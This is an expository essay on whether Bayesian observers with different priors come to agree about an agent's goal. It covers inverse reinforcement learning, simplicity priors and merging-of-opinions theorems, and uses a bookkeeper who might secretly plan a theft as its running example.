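# Do Observers with Different Priors Come to Agree about an Agent's Goal?

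## Where does a prior enter when we infer a goal from behaviour?

Goal inference means trying to work out what an agent wants from what it does. Biologists do it when they model how animals learn, economists when they infer a buyer's preferences from purchases, and card players when they guess what an opponent is trying to do. The same behaviour usually fits several goals, so an observer's conclusion depends partly on which goals they thought likely before they started watching. Bayesian statisticians, who treat learning as revising probabilities, call this earlier view a prior. Two observers with different priors can watch the same agent, reason correctly, and still reach different conclusions about its goal.

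Suppose a firm employs a bookkeeper, and two observers see every entry the bookkeeper makes. They have three goal hypotheses, that is, three claims about the goal the bookkeeper pursues:

- Goal A: keep the accounts correct.
- Goal S: finish quickly.
- Goal T: keep the accounts correct until a large transfer can be taken unnoticed.

A situation is decisive for rival goals when they predict different actions in it. Ordinary work provides many decisive situations for A and S. When an invoice does not match the order, a bookkeeper with goal A rings the supplier, while one with goal S just books the figure. Any entry that takes longer to get right can distinguish the two goals in this way, and such entries turn up every week. None of them helps to distinguish A from T, because a bookkeeper with goal T also rings the supplier. Years of careful work are a good way to get people to stop checking.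 A and T predict different actions only when a large sum passes through the bookkeeper's hands and nobody is looking, which may happen once in a career or never.

### From actions to odds

Write D for all the behaviour seen so far. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each goal after seeing D, and dividing the result for one goal by the result for another gives

P(A | D) / P(T | D) = (P(A) / P(T)) × (P(D | A) / P(D | T)).

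The left side is the posterior odds, the ratio of the two goals' probabilities after the evidence. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the same ratio before the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the behaviour is if the goal is A than if it is T. The overall probability of D appears in both posteriors and cancels, so an observer doesn't need to compute it, which would require averaging over every goal on the list.

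Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the product into a sum. One bit of evidence is then a factor of two in the likelihood ratio, and bits from successive independent actions add up. An action that is equally probable under both goals contributes zero bits.

If two observers agree on the likelihood ratio, each multiplies their own prior odds by the same number. An observer whose prior odds were eight times the other's will therefore still have odds eight times the other's after ten years of ledgers. The prior stays in the formula, but the difference between the observers' probabilities can shrink. Once both sets of odds run into the millions, both observers are practically certain, and the factor of eight barely affects their probabilities. This is what people mean when they say a prior washes out, and it needs a likelihood ratio that keeps growing.

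To compute a likelihood ratio, the observers need a choice model, an assumption about how a goal produces actions that gives the probability of each action. The goal "keep the accounts correct" doesn't by itself determine how often a bookkeeper who has it will make a mistake.

Machine learning has a well-developed version of this inference, called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function, a rule that assigns each situation a number according to how desirable it is. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to recover the reward function from behaviour that they assumed to be optimal. They found that a large set of reward functions usually makes the same behaviour optimal, which they called degeneracy, and they used heuristics to pick one from the set.

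Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the whole set of candidate rewards and assigned a probability to each. In their opening example, an agent on a small map of states keeps returning to one of them. From there it moves by chance either back to the same state or to one of two others. The agent may value the state it returns to, or it may value one of the other two and return to the first only to get there. The behaviour fits all three explanations, so Ramachandran and Amir wanted a distribution over rewards rather than a single answer.

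The simplest choice model is perfect optimisation, in which the agent takes only actions that are best for its goal. Under this model, a single slip permanently reduces the true goal's probability to zero. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for mistakes with fixed error rates. In each situation, the best actions all have the same probability, and the other actions all have another, typically smaller one. Setting the smaller probability to zero gives the perfect optimiser again, and making the two equal gives an agent that acts at random. With fixed error rates, a bookkeeper with goal A nearly always rings the supplier, and one with goal S seldom does.

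Fixed error rates treat a trivial mistake and a ruinous one alike. The usual alternative, the noisy-optimiser or Boltzmann model, makes costly mistakes rarer. In the form that *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives, the probability of action a in situation s under reward function R is

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, b, R)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to the agent. Q(s, a, R) is the long-run reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts well afterwards. The number α measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. At zero it chooses blindly, and as α grows it approaches the perfect optimiser. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another leaves exp(α × the difference in their Q values), so only the gap between the options matters, scaled by α.

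To multiply such probabilities over a whole record, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent tries to maximise its reward without exploring, and that its way of acting stays fixed over time. The second assumption would fail for a trainee still learning the ledger software, or for a bookkeeper whose goal changed halfway through the year.

The prior is an explicit term in the formula, and Ramachandran and Amir suggest several choices for it. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's rewards can spread probability evenly over all rewards within some range. One who thinks that most situations matter little to the agent can use a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, both of which concentrate probability near zero. For planning problems, where the agent has a few goal states and is indifferent to many others, they suggest a prior with peaks at the high and low ends of the range. Ng and Russell's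 older algorithm uses a heuristic instead of an explicit prior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the agent's behaviour is optimal and fully known, this algorithm returns exactly the reward function that a Bayesian with a Laplacian prior would rank as most probable.

Prior opinion also enters in two less obvious ways, through the list of candidate goals and through the choice model. Melo and Lopes work with a finite sample of reward functions, as any practical method must in some form, and attach a prior weight to each. A goal missing from the list has a weight of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise, so an observer who has never thought of goal T will not infer it from the ledgers. As for the choice model, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the framework accepts any model of the agent, and that each one yields a different likelihood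 function. Two observers who disagree about how careful bookkeepers are will therefore compute different likelihood ratios from the same page.

### Simplicity and the language that measures it

Many people, asked why they favour goal A over goal T, would say that A is simpler. A simplicity prior makes this precise. Write each hypothesis h as a program in some language, let L(h) be the length in bits of the shortest such program, and give h a prior weight of

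2^(−L(h)).

A description of L bits gets a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. That weight equals the chance of producing a particular L-bit program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Researchers use something like a prior whenever they try to keep contrived goals from explaining every behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), for instance, uses sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity. It samples reward functions that attach a reward to only some of the possible moves, so that convoluted rewards don't count as explanations of whatever the agent happens to do.

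Under a simplicity prior, the prior odds of A against T are 2 raised to the power L(T) − L(A), so description length and evidence can both be measured in bits. If T takes twenty more bits to write down than A, an observer needs twenty bits of evidence for T over A before the two goals are equally probable.

But L depends on the language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates this with a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Call an emerald grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has yet. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Green seems simpler only to someone whose language has a basic word for green and must define grue using other words. Neth describes "gruesome" programming languages that reverse this order, so that a run of zeros that later switches to ones has a shorter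 program than an endless run of zeros.

Goal T is structured much like grue, in that it requires correct accounts up to a point and then something else. In plain English, T looks longer than goal A because it reads as A with an extra clause. But A can also be the longer one, even in a language that isn't contrived. An observer might have a short expression for personal gain but need pages of bookkeeping rules to spell out "correct accounts". For that observer, T might be "get rich without being caught", with the careful ledgers following as a means, and A would be longer.

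How far apart can two languages be? A theorem that Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each found independently in the 1960s, the invariance theorem, sets a limit for any given pair. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, give the argument. Write, once, an interpreter in the first language that runs programs of the second. Put it in front of the shortest program for any object in the second language, and the result is a program for that object in the first. So the first language never needs more than the second plus the length of the interpreter, and the same holds the other way round:

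|L₁(h) − L₂(h)| < C for every h.

The constant C depends on the two languages, not on h. The gap in the odds between two hypotheses can reach nearly 2C bits, since one language may favour A by almost C bits while the other favours T by as much.

The theorem does not limit how large C can be. As Delahaye and Zenil explain, anyone can take a language in which some string needs a long program and design another that is identical except that one very short command runs that program. The long program is now built into the language, so its length is not counted. The same method can reverse the order of any two strings when they are ranked by complexity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) applies it to goals. In a contrived language, the single symbol "0" can encode any chosen combination of reward and choice model, while the encoding of every other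 combination is extremely long.

In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) distinguishes two readings of the theorem. If we fix two languages and let a string of data grow, the string's complexities per symbol in the two languages converge. But if we fix the string first and choose the languages afterwards, the difference between its complexities "can be literally anything". The dispute over the bookkeeper is closer to the second case. The ledger grows every day, but the descriptions of A and T stay the same length, so the observers' disagreement about those lengths doesn't shrink, and only the evidence could overcome it.

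Observers can have very different priors even if none of them uses a contrived language. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's expectation that reasonable choices of language would give complexity estimates differing by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That difference is small when compressing a library, but in a dispute about goals, a hundred bits changes the prior odds by a factor of about 10^30.

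*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one reference machine, chosen so that the interpreters for other languages are short. This would work, but observers who can agree on the machine have already agreed on most of the prior. Requiring a "natural" machine, meaning one with a short interpreter on some reference machine, doesn't help either, because observers then have to choose that reference machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concedes.

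### Agreement about what?

So the two observers may start with very different priors, and neither can show that the other's is mistaken. The usual Bayesian reply, which Neth discusses for simplicity priors, is that the differences disappear with enough data. Whether the initial disagreement about the bookkeeper stops mattering depends on what the observers are supposed to agree about.

The two observers might agree on the bookkeeper's next actions. Both expect the bookkeeper to reconcile Tuesday's receipts and query the occasional invoice, and they give this nearly the same probability. Theorems on the merging of opinions concern this kind of agreement. They give conditions under which two observers' forecasts of all future observations converge.

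Two observers might agree on the goal, for example by each putting nearly all their probability on A. This is a stronger condition than agreeing on forecasts. If one observer is almost sure of A and the other is evenly split between A and T, their forecasts for next month will still be the same as long as no unguarded transfer is expected.

Or the observers might agree on what the agent would do in new situations. Ramachandran and Amir give predicting such behaviour as a reason for wanting the reward function. When the environment changes, someone who knows the reward can work out the new behaviour, but a record of the old behaviour may not help. Suppose the firm considers giving the bookkeeper sole control of its payments. What the bookkeeper would do with that control is off-path behaviour, which means conduct in a situation that has not arisen and won't arise if the firm decides against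 the change.

Observers who agree on the goal and share a choice model will agree on conduct in every situation. But observers can agree about conduct in every possible situation without being able to determine the goal, because goals in the same equivalence class predict exactly the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward does not change what a perfect optimiser does. The firm does not need to distinguish between such goals. Before it hands over the payments, though, it needs to know whether the goal is A or T, and it cannot learn this from the forecasts on which both observers already agree.

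## What do the convergence theorems prove?

The merging theorems concern forecasts, while other theorems concern hypotheses. These give conditions under which an observer becomes nearly certain of the true hypothesis, and two observers who are both nearly certain of it also agree with each other. Applying them to the bookkeeper requires knowing that the ledgers are enough to tell the goals apart. The merging theorems don't require this, so they are easier to apply, but we learn less about the goal from them.

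### Becoming certain of a hypothesis

The simplest result is in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics*, from 1954. An observer has a finite list of hypotheses, one of them true, and gives each a positive prior probability. The data are independent draws from a single distribution, which depends on the true hypothesis, and no two hypotheses on the list share a distribution. Then, with probability 1,

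P(true hypothesis | x₁, …, xₙ) → 1 as n grows.

The reason is that bits of evidence add up. Suppose a bookkeeper with goal A rings the supplier for 95 per cent of mismatched invoices, and one with goal S for 20 per cent. Each call gives 2.2 bits of evidence for A, and each failure to call gives 4 bits against. If the goal is A, the average is about 1.9 bits per invoice in favour of A. By the law of large numbers, the running total grows at roughly that rate, so it eventually outweighs any prior odds. For A against T, the average on ordinary invoices is zero, so the pair violates Savage's condition until an unguarded transfer turns up.

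In 1949, Joseph Doob had already proved a more general result that allows infinitely many hypotheses, such as every possible rate of calling between 0 and 1. According to QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions*, the posterior concentrates at the true value, except possibly for a set of values whose total prior probability is zero.

Doob's theorem is a weak guarantee because it only promises convergence with probability one under the observer's own prior. An observer who is certain of goal A satisfies it trivially, since that prior gives A probability one. The exceptions the theorem allows can also matter in practice. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and David Freedman studied how to estimate the centre of a distribution when the shape of the errors is unknown, using a standard prior, the Dirichlet process, for the shape. For some true values that the prior does not rule out, the posterior never settles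 on the truth, however much data arrives.

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, did without repeated experiments altogether. They assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal language that contains arithmetic and some empirical terms. A "world" makes each sentence true or false. The observer checks a series of sentences one by one, and the series is separating if any two different worlds disagree about at least one sentence in it. Given a separating series, they prove two things, each with probability 1:

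- For any sentence, the observer's probability for it tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false.
- If two priors are compatible, the largest gap between the two observers' probabilities, taken over all sentences of the language, tends to 0.

Compatible priors give zero probability to the same events. Gaifman and Snir call it dogmatism to give a consistent sentence zero probability, so compatible observers are equally dogmatic. The first result implies that the two observers come to agree about each sentence, but possibly at a different time for each. The second implies that, after some time, they are close on every sentence at once.

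The observer may also choose each test in light of earlier results. If only one question matters, the evidence needs to separate only the worlds that differ on it. If the bookkeeper's observers think it possible that no unguarded transfer will ever arise, some of the worlds they consider possible have identical ledgers but different goals. The ledger does not separate those worlds, so the theorem does not guarantee that either observer learns whether the goal is T.

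### When forecasts merge

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that avoids the question of separation, because it concerns only what the observers expect to see. Let P and Q be two observers' probabilities over all possible infinite records. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference they have about any event:

‖P − Q‖ = sup |P(E) − Q(E)|, taken over all events E.

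The distance is 0 if the two observers agree about everything and 1 if one is certain of an event that the other rules out. At a distance of 0.01, their probabilities differ by at most one percentage point on any question about the record.

The condition is absolute continuity. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. In other words, P leaves open everything that Q leaves open. If this holds, then with probability 1 according to Q,

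‖P(· | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(· | x₁, …, xₙ)‖ → 0 as n grows.

The observers come to agree about next Tuesday's entries and also about events that depend on the whole infinite future, such as whether the accounts will ever fail to balance. If the condition holds in both directions, both observers are certain beforehand that their predictions will merge.

The proof, which QuantEcon gives in full, follows a likelihood ratio. Here the ratio compares the two observers rather than two goals:

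Zₙ = Q(x₁, …, xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ).

Imagine that observer P sells bets on each new ledger entry at prices P considers fair. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and always spreads it over the possible entries in proportion to Q's probabilities. After n entries the gambler's capital is exactly Zₙ. Since P considers the bets fair, P expects the capital after the next entry to equal the capital now:

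Σ P(x | past) × Zₙ × Q(x | past) / P(x | past) = Zₙ × Σ Q(x | past) = Zₙ.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. Doob also proved that a martingale that never falls below zero converges with probability 1. If it kept swinging between a low level and a high one, someone could repeatedly buy at the low level and sell at the high one, and so expect a profit from fair bets, which is impossible.

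So Zₙ approaches some limit Z. Absolute continuity guarantees that Z is the true ratio of Q to P for the complete infinite record, and according to Q it is positive with probability 1. Once the observers have seen n entries, the ratio of their probabilities for the rest of the record is Z/Zₙ, which tends to 1. The distance between their forecasts works out as

dₙ = E_P[ |Z − Zₙ| given the past ] / (2Zₙ),

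in which the numerator shrinks to zero while the denominator settles at a positive number.

Zₙ does not have to approach 1. QuantEcon simulates two observers of a coin, a sceptic who initially expects heads one time in nine and an optimist who expects it eight times in nine. If the coin lands heads 65 per cent of the time, the logarithm of Zₙ settles near −4.33. The optimist's prior gave the whole record of flips about 76 times the probability that the sceptic's did. This factor stays about the same as they keep watching, although their disagreement about future flips disappears.

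This argument holds even if the observations are not independent and their probabilities change over time. The probability of the next entry can depend on everything before it. An agent's behaviour is usually like that. The bookkeeper, for example, is more careful after an audit and remembers which suppliers overcharge. Unlike Savage's theorem, Blackwell and Dubins's applies to such a record.

The condition is easy to meet when the list of goals is short. Suppose both observers use the same choice model. The first gives A, S and T probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the second gives them 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. Each observer's probability for a record is an average over the three goals, weighted by these numbers. The second observer's probability for any record is therefore between a third of the first's and twelve times the first's. Neither observer rules out anything the other allows,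 so their forecasts merge. If one of them had left T off the list, the condition might have failed.

### Simplicity priors and Solomonoff's bound

Observers who measure simplicity in different languages may have far more extreme differences, but the condition still holds between them. By the invariance theorem, no hypothesis is more than C bits longer in one language than in the other. Each hypothesis therefore has at least 2^(−C) times as much weight under one prior as under the other. Adding up over all hypotheses gives

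M₁(x) ≥ 2^(−C) M₂(x) for every record x,

and the same with M₁ and M₂ exchanged. Each prior dominates the other up to a constant. The constant may be minute, but absolute continuity only requires it to be greater than zero.

Solomonoff's prior includes programs that print a few symbols and then stop, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, therefore calls it a semimeasure. A goal combined with a choice model always gives probabilities for the next action that add up to 1, so the argument works for a list of such goals once each observer has rescaled the weights to add up to 1.

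Dominance also limits how wrong an observer's forecasts can be. Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a sequence of zeros and ones comes from a distribution μ, and the observer's prior gives μ the weight w, then

E Σ (M(1 | past) − μ(1 | past))² ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

The sum runs over all time, and the expectation is with respect to μ. Each term compares two probabilities for the next symbol, so it is the squared error of one forecast.

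The constant ½ comes from two steps. Hutter shows that the relative entropy between μ and the observer's mixture, a measure of how much worse the mixture predicts than μ does, is at most ln(1/w). This relative entropy is a sum of one term per symbol, and each term is at least twice the squared error of that symbol's forecast. So the squared errors add up to at most half of ln(1/w).

If an observer has a simplicity prior and it takes K bits to describe the truth, μ, in the observer's language, the bound on total expected squared error is about 0.35 × K. When the description takes 100 bits, the total is at most 35, however long the record. If T takes twenty more bits to describe than A, the bound is about 7 higher when T is true than when A is true.

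The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. Suppose the bookkeeper has goal T and the observer thinks A far more likely. The observer can forecast almost perfectly for twenty years and then give the theft a probability near zero on the day it happens. The squared error on that day is close to 1, which is well within the bound.

### Players who learn to predict each other

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied the Blackwell-Dubins theorem to game theory in 1993. They considered players who play the same game repeatedly, each starting with a probability distribution over the others' strategies and choosing the best response to it. Such players will eventually agree about the future course of play if they start out agreeing about what is possible, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) summarise the argument in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*.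 Kalai and Lehrer concluded that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

A simple way to meet the condition is for each player to give the others' actual strategies some positive probability, known as a "grain of truth". If two shops set prices every week, and the first gives the second's actual strategy a probability of 1 per cent, then the probability the first shop gives to any run of prices is at least a hundredth of the true probability. This is the same kind of dominance that underlies Solomonoff's bound, here with a weight of 0.01.

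But players can learn to predict each other without learning each other's strategies. Suppose both shops keep their prices high for years because each believes that undercutting the other would start a ruinous price war. Each predicts the other's prices perfectly, but because this belief keeps them from cutting prices, neither sees how the other would respond to a cut. One of them may be quite wrong about that response and not find out.

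*Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of agreement about forecasts. Strong merging is the Blackwell-Dubins kind, in which the observers come to agree about every event in the infinite future. Weak merging requires them to agree only about events within some fixed number of steps, say the next ten entries. *Compatible measures and merging* (1996) introduces a still weaker notion, almost weak merging, which requires forecasts of the near future to agree only at a "full" sequence of times, meaning all but a vanishing share of them. This would be good enough for judging an accountant's average performance, but a single unguarded transfer could easily fall at one of the excepted times.

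The coin example shows how much strong and weak merging can differ. After 600 flips, the sceptic's and the optimist's forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point, but the distance between their forecasts for the whole future is still 0.23. The coin actually lands heads 65 per cent of the time, and both observers' forecasts for the next flip converge to that rate. But each started with a smooth prior over all possible rates, which gives zero probability to any single one. The event "the long-run share of heads is exactly 65 per cent" has a true probability of 1, but both observers give it probability 0 however many flips they see. As QuantEcon points out, each observer's total variation distance from the truth therefore stays at 1, even though the observers merge strongly with each other.

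Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees merging only "with probability 1", so it doesn't cover this record, whose long-run frequency both observers gave a probability of zero. The observers still merge on it, but proving this requires the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, which shows that both posteriors approach the same bell curve.

### Discrediting a forecaster

"With probability 1" always means probability 1 under somebody's prior. Gaifman and Snir call their results "inner answers" because the certainty of convergence comes from the prior itself, so the theorem can't justify the prior. An observer who is certain that agreement will come may be wrong.

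*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (Vovk, 2023) replaces this certainty with a betting game. At each step, two forecasters announce probabilities for the entire future. A third player, Sceptic, starts with a capital of 1 against each forecaster and bets at the prices set by their probabilities, without ever going into debt. If Sceptic's capital against a forecaster grows without limit, that forecaster is discredited, because the prices were supposed to be fair. Vovk proves that Sceptic has a strategy which guarantees that either the forecasts converge in total variation or at least one forecaster is discredited. The result holds for every sequence of observations and does not assume absolute continuity.

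A small example shows why Sceptic can't lose to both forecasters. Suppose the first forecaster gives a call to the supplier a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.2. Sceptic bets against the call with the first forecaster and on the call with the second. Sceptic sets the stakes so that, whether or not the call happens, the capital held against one forecaster grows by a factor of 2.5 and the capital held against the other shrinks to 0.625 of its previous value. The product of the two capitals therefore rises by a factor of about 1.56 every time. If the forecasters keep disagreeing like this, the product grows without limit, so at least one of them must be losing badly.

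For forecasts of the next observation only, Vovk gives an inequality that holds at every finite time. When the observation has two possible values, it amounts to

Σ (p − q)² ≤ ln K₁ + ln K₂,

where p and q are the two forecasts at each step and K₁ and K₂ are Sceptic's capitals under a suitable strategy. If neither capital has passed 1,000, the sum is below 14, so the forecasters have differed by ten percentage points or more on fewer than 1,400 entries. Vovk (2008), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, had earlier obtained results on merging that likewise apply to individual sequences and don't depend on a limit.

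All this assumes that the forecasters see what happened. Vovk also considers forecasters who are never sure of the evidence, for whom the guarantee can fail. If two forecasters hold different, fixed opinions and no outcome ever becomes known, Sceptic can't win anything from either of them, and they go on disagreeing. The result holds again if the forecasters' probabilities for each finite stretch of observations converge.

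### One path and no deadline

When two observers' forecasts merge, the observers come to agree about what will appear in the record that is actually unfolding, which might include the theft that goal T predicts. If the observers who give T probabilities of 0.05 and 0.60 both think there is a probability r that a large transfer will one day go unguarded, their probabilities for a theft differ by about 0.55 × r. For their forecasts to merge, this difference must shrink to zero, so either the evidence brings their opinions of T together or both come to believe that the opportunity will never arise.

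The second way is much easier. If the firm requires two signatures on every large payment, and both observers trust the rule completely, r drops to zero that day. Their forecasts about theft now match, but their probabilities for T are still 0.05 and 0.60. Total variation distance does not measure their disagreement about what the bookkeeper would do without the second signature, because they don't expect to see any record of that.

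The theorems also don't establish how long convergence takes. Gaifman and Snir write that nobody can estimate how long "in the long run" is without further assumptions, and they connect this with Goodman's puzzle about grue. Vovk considers it a big disadvantage that his own result for the infinite future is only asymptotic.

Disagreement can grow before it disappears. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible outcomes. One observer considers them equally likely. The other rules out the first outcome, agrees with the first observer about the next three, and considers the fifth twice as likely as the first observer does. The distance between their probabilities is 0.20. They then learn whether the outcome is among the first two or the last three. The expected distance after this news is 0.30 under the first observer's probabilities and 0.23 under the second's. The next observation reveals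 the outcome and brings the distance to zero. Similarly, two people who have watched the bookkeeper for ten years and disagree more than when they started may both have reasoned correctly, and they can't learn from the theorems how many more years they will have to wait.

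## When do two observers fail to meet the theorems' conditions?

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires absolute continuity, and two observers can violate that condition even if both give every finite ledger a positive probability. Suppose the first is certain that the bookkeeper rings the supplier for 80 per cent of mismatched invoices, independently each time, and the second is certain that the figure is 90 per cent. Neither has any doubt about the rate, so no invoice changes either forecast, and the forecasts still differ by ten percentage points after a million invoices.

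The observers fail to meet the condition because the second gives probability 1 to the event that the share of calls tends to 90 per cent, while the first gives it probability 0. This event depends on the whole infinite record.

Miller and Sanchirico discuss a pair like this and turn the disagreement into bets. On each mismatched invoice, the first observer pays the second £3 if the bookkeeper rings, and the second pays the first £17 if not. The second expects to gain 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 17 = £1 per invoice, and the first expects to gain 0.2 × 17 − 0.8 × 3 = £1. By the law of large numbers, each is certain that they will average a £1 profit per invoice in the long run, though they can't both be right.

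Miller and Sanchirico use such bets to prove the Blackwell-Dubins theorem by contradiction. If two observers keep disagreeing by some fixed amount, they can keep making bets that both expect to win, each starting after the last has paid out. Each observer is then certain of winning on average in the long run, and absolute continuity rules out such opposite certainties. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that assuming absolute continuity comes close to assuming agreement. They suggest that the condition looks harmless because in finite problems it excludes only dogmatism. With infinite records, however, every observer has to give some events probability zero, and the condition requires the two observers' choices of these events to be compatible.

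### Priors drawn at random

Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, study how often two people's priors would be compatible if the two were drawn at random from a population. A prior over infinite records amounts to a list of forecasts for the next action, one for each possible past, so a population can be described as a probability distribution over such lists. They prove that, for a wide range of populations, the two observers almost surely have no chance of merging, even weakly. The two priors are also mutually singular, which means that each observer is certain the record will fall in a set that the other rules out.

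The theorem requires one of two conditions to hold along every record. Either the forecasts in the population don't concentrate on particular values as the record grows, or forecasts far apart in the record are nearly independent and keep varying across the population. The first holds, for example, if each person is certain of some fixed rate of calls and these rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two people drawn from this population have no chance of sharing a rate. The second holds, for example, if a separate coin toss decides, for each person and each possible past, whether the forecast is 1/3 or 2/3. Two people then have an even chance of differing by a third at every step, so they differ infinitely often.

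Miller and Sanchirico point out that some such condition is necessary, because people drawn from a population with a shared prior agree immediately. Their conditions describe populations whose members have very little in common. In the coin-toss example, a person's forecast after ten careful years is unrelated to their forecast after nine.

Every prior merges with itself, so the theorem also implies that the draw has no chance of producing any particular prior, and therefore no chance of producing a member of any given countable collection. The priors that a program can specify form such a collection, which includes simplicity priors. So the result gives no reason to expect disagreement between two observers who both use simplicity priors. It does show that merging depends on what the priors have in common, which Bayes' rule can't supply by itself.

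### Consensus or polarisation

Absolute continuity can also hold in part. Any prior P splits, relative to another prior Q, into two pieces:

P = δ Pₐ + (1 − δ) Pₛ.

Here Pₐ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, Pₛ and Q are mutually singular, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, assume that Q gives positive probability to every finite record that P does, and that the evidence eventually settles every event the observers consider. They prove that, under P, the total variation distance goes to 0 (merging) with probability δ and to 1 (polarisation) with probability 1 − δ. An observer with prior P therefore can't coherently expect the distance to settle at 0.6 or to oscillate for ever.

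For example, suppose the first observer is 70 per cent sure that the bookkeeper's rate of calls is 80 per cent and 30 per cent sure that it is 90 per cent, while the second is certain that it is 80 per cent. Then δ is 0.7 for the first observer, who sees a 30 per cent chance that the two will end up as far apart as possible. The second is certain that they will merge. If the rate is 90 per cent, they polarise, although their forecasts for the next invoice differ by only ten percentage points. The distance goes to 1 because they disagree completely about the long-run rate.

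The proof treats P as a coin with bias δ that selects either Pₐ or Pₛ. If it selects Pₐ, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies merging. If it selects Pₛ, one observer is certain of something that the other rules out, and no evidence can change a probability of 0 or 1. So, under the same assumptions, an observer who is certain of merging must have a prior that is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, and no weaker condition would guarantee strong merging. Kalai and Lehrer had already proved that the condition is necessary for a narrower kind of evidence.

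Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. Absolute continuity is a relation between two priors, and on a large enough space no single prior gives positive probability to every event that some other prior does. Nor does it measure how close two priors are. If one prior gives an event probability 0 and the other gives it one in a million, they violate the condition, but assigning it 0.01 and 0.99 doesn't.

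Observers can also move apart over a short record when neither rules anything out. Nielsen and Stewart show that two observers move apart about a hypothesis exactly when the evidence makes the less confident one doubt it more and the more confident one believe it more. Suppose the bookkeeper never takes a holiday. One observer takes this as a sign of diligence, while the other takes it as a sign of fraud, because people hiding a fraud don't like a colleague to cover for them. The two disagree about the likelihood ratio, so sharing the evidence doesn't help them agree.

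When absolute continuity fails, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues suggest in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that the observers pool their priors. Each adopts a weighted average of everyone's priors, in which their own can still have 99 per cent of the weight. Nobody then rules out what another allows, so their forecasts merge. This would work for the observers who were certain of 80 and 90 per cent. But no evidence would lead them to pool their priors, so they would need some other reason, such as wanting to consider the other view.

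### When neither observer has thought of the truth

Two observers who meet the condition can still fail to merge if neither considers the true hypothesis. Suppose both consider only two call rates, 25 and 75 per cent. The first thinks them equally likely, and the second gives the higher rate odds of 8 to 1. Each call multiplies both observers' odds on the higher rate by three, and each missed call divides them by three.

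If the bookkeeper in fact rings half the time, the numbers of calls and missed calls will be equal infinitely often. Each time, the observers return to their original odds and again forecast the next call at 50 and 69 per cent. The theorem doesn't cover this record because both observers gave probability zero to a long-run rate of one half. In Vovk's betting game, Sceptic would discredit at least one of the observers.

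In 1966 Robert Berk showed that, under fairly general conditions, an observer whose list of hypotheses omits the truth ends up concentrating probability on the hypotheses nearest the truth. The nearest hypotheses are those with the lowest relative entropy, which here is the average number of bits per observation by which a hypothesis predicts worse than the truth does. If two hypotheses are equally near, as in the example, the observer may never settle on either.

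The hypothesis that best predicts an agent's behaviour may include the wrong goal. In the earlier bookkeeper example, the observers expected calls for 95 per cent of mismatched invoices under goal A and 20 per cent under goal S. Suppose the bookkeeper has goal A but is overworked and calls for only 60 per cent. Predictions from goal A then lose 0.80 bits per invoice and predictions from goal S lose 0.55, so an observer with those expectations becomes certain that the bookkeeper only wants to finish quickly. A second observer, who expects calls for only 70 per cent from an accurate bookkeeper, loses 0.03 bits per invoice with goal A and becomes certain of goal A. Both observers see the same ledger, and each further year of records makes them more certain of different goals.

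### Certain of one's own success

Observers whose lists omit the truth don't expect any of this. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, considers such confidence a fault in the Bayesian account of rationality ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). His argument uses questions that no finite record can settle, such as whether the bookkeeper will, from some day on, ring about every mismatched invoice. Belot calls an observer open-minded about such a question if, after any record, some continuation would bring the observer's probability of "yes" to at least one half and another would bring it below one half.

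Anyone who controls the record can keep an open-minded observer from ever settling on an answer. They supply entries that raise the probability to one half, then entries that lower it again, and repeat this forever. Observers who aren't open-minded fail on other records. Belot proves that every prior has infinitely many records on which it fails, and that no finite stretch of evidence excludes them all.

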